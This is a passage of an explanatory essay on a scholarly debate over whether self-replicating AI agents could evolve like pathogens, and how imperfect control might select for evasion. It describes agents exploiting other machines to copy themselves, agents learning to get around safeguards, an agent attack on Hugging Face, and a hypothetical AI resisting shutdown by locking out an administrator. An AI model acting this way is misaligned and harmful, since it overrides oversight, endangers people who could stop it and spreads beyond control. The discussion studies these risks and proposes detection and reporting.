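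Boudry argues in a PNAS commentary that the threat is further off than the paper suggests. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, so they can easily miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses has about a 10% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but would happen about ten times in a million uses. Breeders did manage for thousands of years without understanding genes, as Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?*, but a model with a hidden flaw, unlike a dog with one, may be running in millions of places.

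They disagree about deception too. Boudry argues that a language model only appears to deceive, because its own spread doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. That may be true of a chatbot on a company's servers, but it wouldn't be true of a self-replicating AI, because copies that fooled defenders would leave more copies. Even an agent that only imitates a con artist could talk an employee into giving it a password.

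The sharpest exchange was over the original paper's question of whether AI is approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of spreading in the wild, while AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues replied that their comparison was about the failure to regulate known dangers. They also cited the Palisade study, in which AI agents copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines, although the researchers had told them to do so.

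Boudry is right that AI has no such history, but an AI that can plan may not need one. The models in the Palisade study learned the skills to break into a machine and set up a copy there from training, without any ancestors that had survived by doing so.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the same journal, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a way to tell when a system of agents is moving beyond breeding. They would check whether the system can start new copies by itself; whether its prompts, memories or code persist; whether these vary; whether some variants do better; and whether the agents have access to the outside world. An agent that copies its own text files could meet all five conditions without any change to its model. Rana and Singh don't say how much of each would be too much.

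The two sides agree more on policy than on timing. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which Boudry distrusts because he thinks it has caused deaths by delaying nuclear power and vaccines. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Whether imperfect control breeds evasion

Müller and colleagues warn that any control over AI reproduction that is less than "100% efficient" will select for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the detector example, the copy with the quirk took over for this reason.

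But control can work without being perfect. If a second detector removed 60% of the copies with the quirk after each doubling, their number would shrink by 20% a day, and every kind of copy would be declining. Smallpox, the only human disease people have eradicated, died out even though vaccinators never reached everyone. Control does have to bring R0 below 1 for every variant, including any that appear before the last copies are gone, which is hard when an AI keeps producing new variants on purpose.

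Weak control may be worse than none. Chassang notes that antibiotic doses too low to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones. He argues that agents similarly learn to get around safeguards that block them without containing them. What they learn can then spread to other agents through files and prompts. He concludes that laboratories with poor security impose a risk on everyone else. He also suggests keeping some advanced models in reserve, as doctors do with certain antibiotics, so that rogue agents have no chance to adapt to them.

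Boudry answers that malware and its defenders have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe. People wrote the improvements on both sides, so this history is better evidence about planning than about selection. It shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but an AI could look for weaknesses in many places at once and at any hour. Defenders can use AI too, but someone still has to install the fixes, and many hospitals and owners of cheap devices are slow to do so.

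Because agents can think ahead, Chassang also compares them to insurgents, who plan and hide within a much larger population. Research on insurgencies suggests that civilians are more willing to inform on fighters if the government gives them security and useful services. Similarly, he suggests training ordinary AI agents to recognise misbehaviour in other agents, keep evidence of it and report it to humans.

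The Hugging Face hack shows why this could help. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board did not join the attack, and one of them reasoned that it was "clearly unethical". Any of those 500 could have reported it. But a rogue agent might anticipate informers and try to win them over or avoid them, which bacteria can't do with a patient's doctor.

### Sparing people or treating them as obstacles

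A pathogen can evolve to be milder, but it can't decide to spare a host because it will need that host next year. An AI that foresaw a shortage of engineers could avoid harming them long before the shortage slowed its spread. Such foresight would overcome one weakness of selection, which doesn't act on harm that comes too late to affect which copies spread.

Foresight alone wouldn't solve the problem of the 100 lineages that share the same power stations. Each would still grow faster by doing more harm, even if all of them could see where this led. They would need a way to punish any lineage that damaged the power supply. For example, they could refuse to share compute with it, as the farms in Chassang's simulation refuse to trade. An agreement to do this would protect people only while they were useful. An agent concerned only with finishing a task in the next hour would have no reason to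 join it.

An AI that plans far enough ahead to protect engineers could also foresee that people might switch it off. Many researchers expect AI to resist this, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI continues to exist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Boudry finds the argument weak. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or a very long period of blind selection, and that a language model will do nothing without a request.

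An agent in the middle of a long task can have a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a drive to survive, if it works out that being switched off would stop it from finishing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm as a means to an end, but they did not go as far as harming people because they were in the way.

In the earlier hospital example, the AI does incidental harm by filling the servers that hold patients' records. If an administrator starts deleting its copies and the AI locks her out of the system to stop her, the harm becomes instrumental. Some pathogens also damage their hosts' defences, as the later myxoma strains did when they made rabbits' immune systems collapse. But unlike the virus, the AI could identify a threat in advance and lock the administrator out before she deleted anything.

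In the model of harm and growth from the earlier comparison with virulence, harm always led people to remove more copies, which gave the AI a reason to hold back. That model would no longer hold if the AI could harm people to stop them from removing it, because the removal rate r would then fall. With b = 0.4 and d = 0.1, lowering r from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the level of harm at which the AI grows fastest from 0.25 to 1, the maximum.

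The people at risk would also change. Incidental harm falls on people who need the same machines or electricity as the AI, while instrumental harm falls on people who could stop it. Moving the patients' records to separate servers would protect the patients from an AI that had only taken up the space, but it wouldn't protect the administrator from an AI that had a reason to keep her from deleting it.
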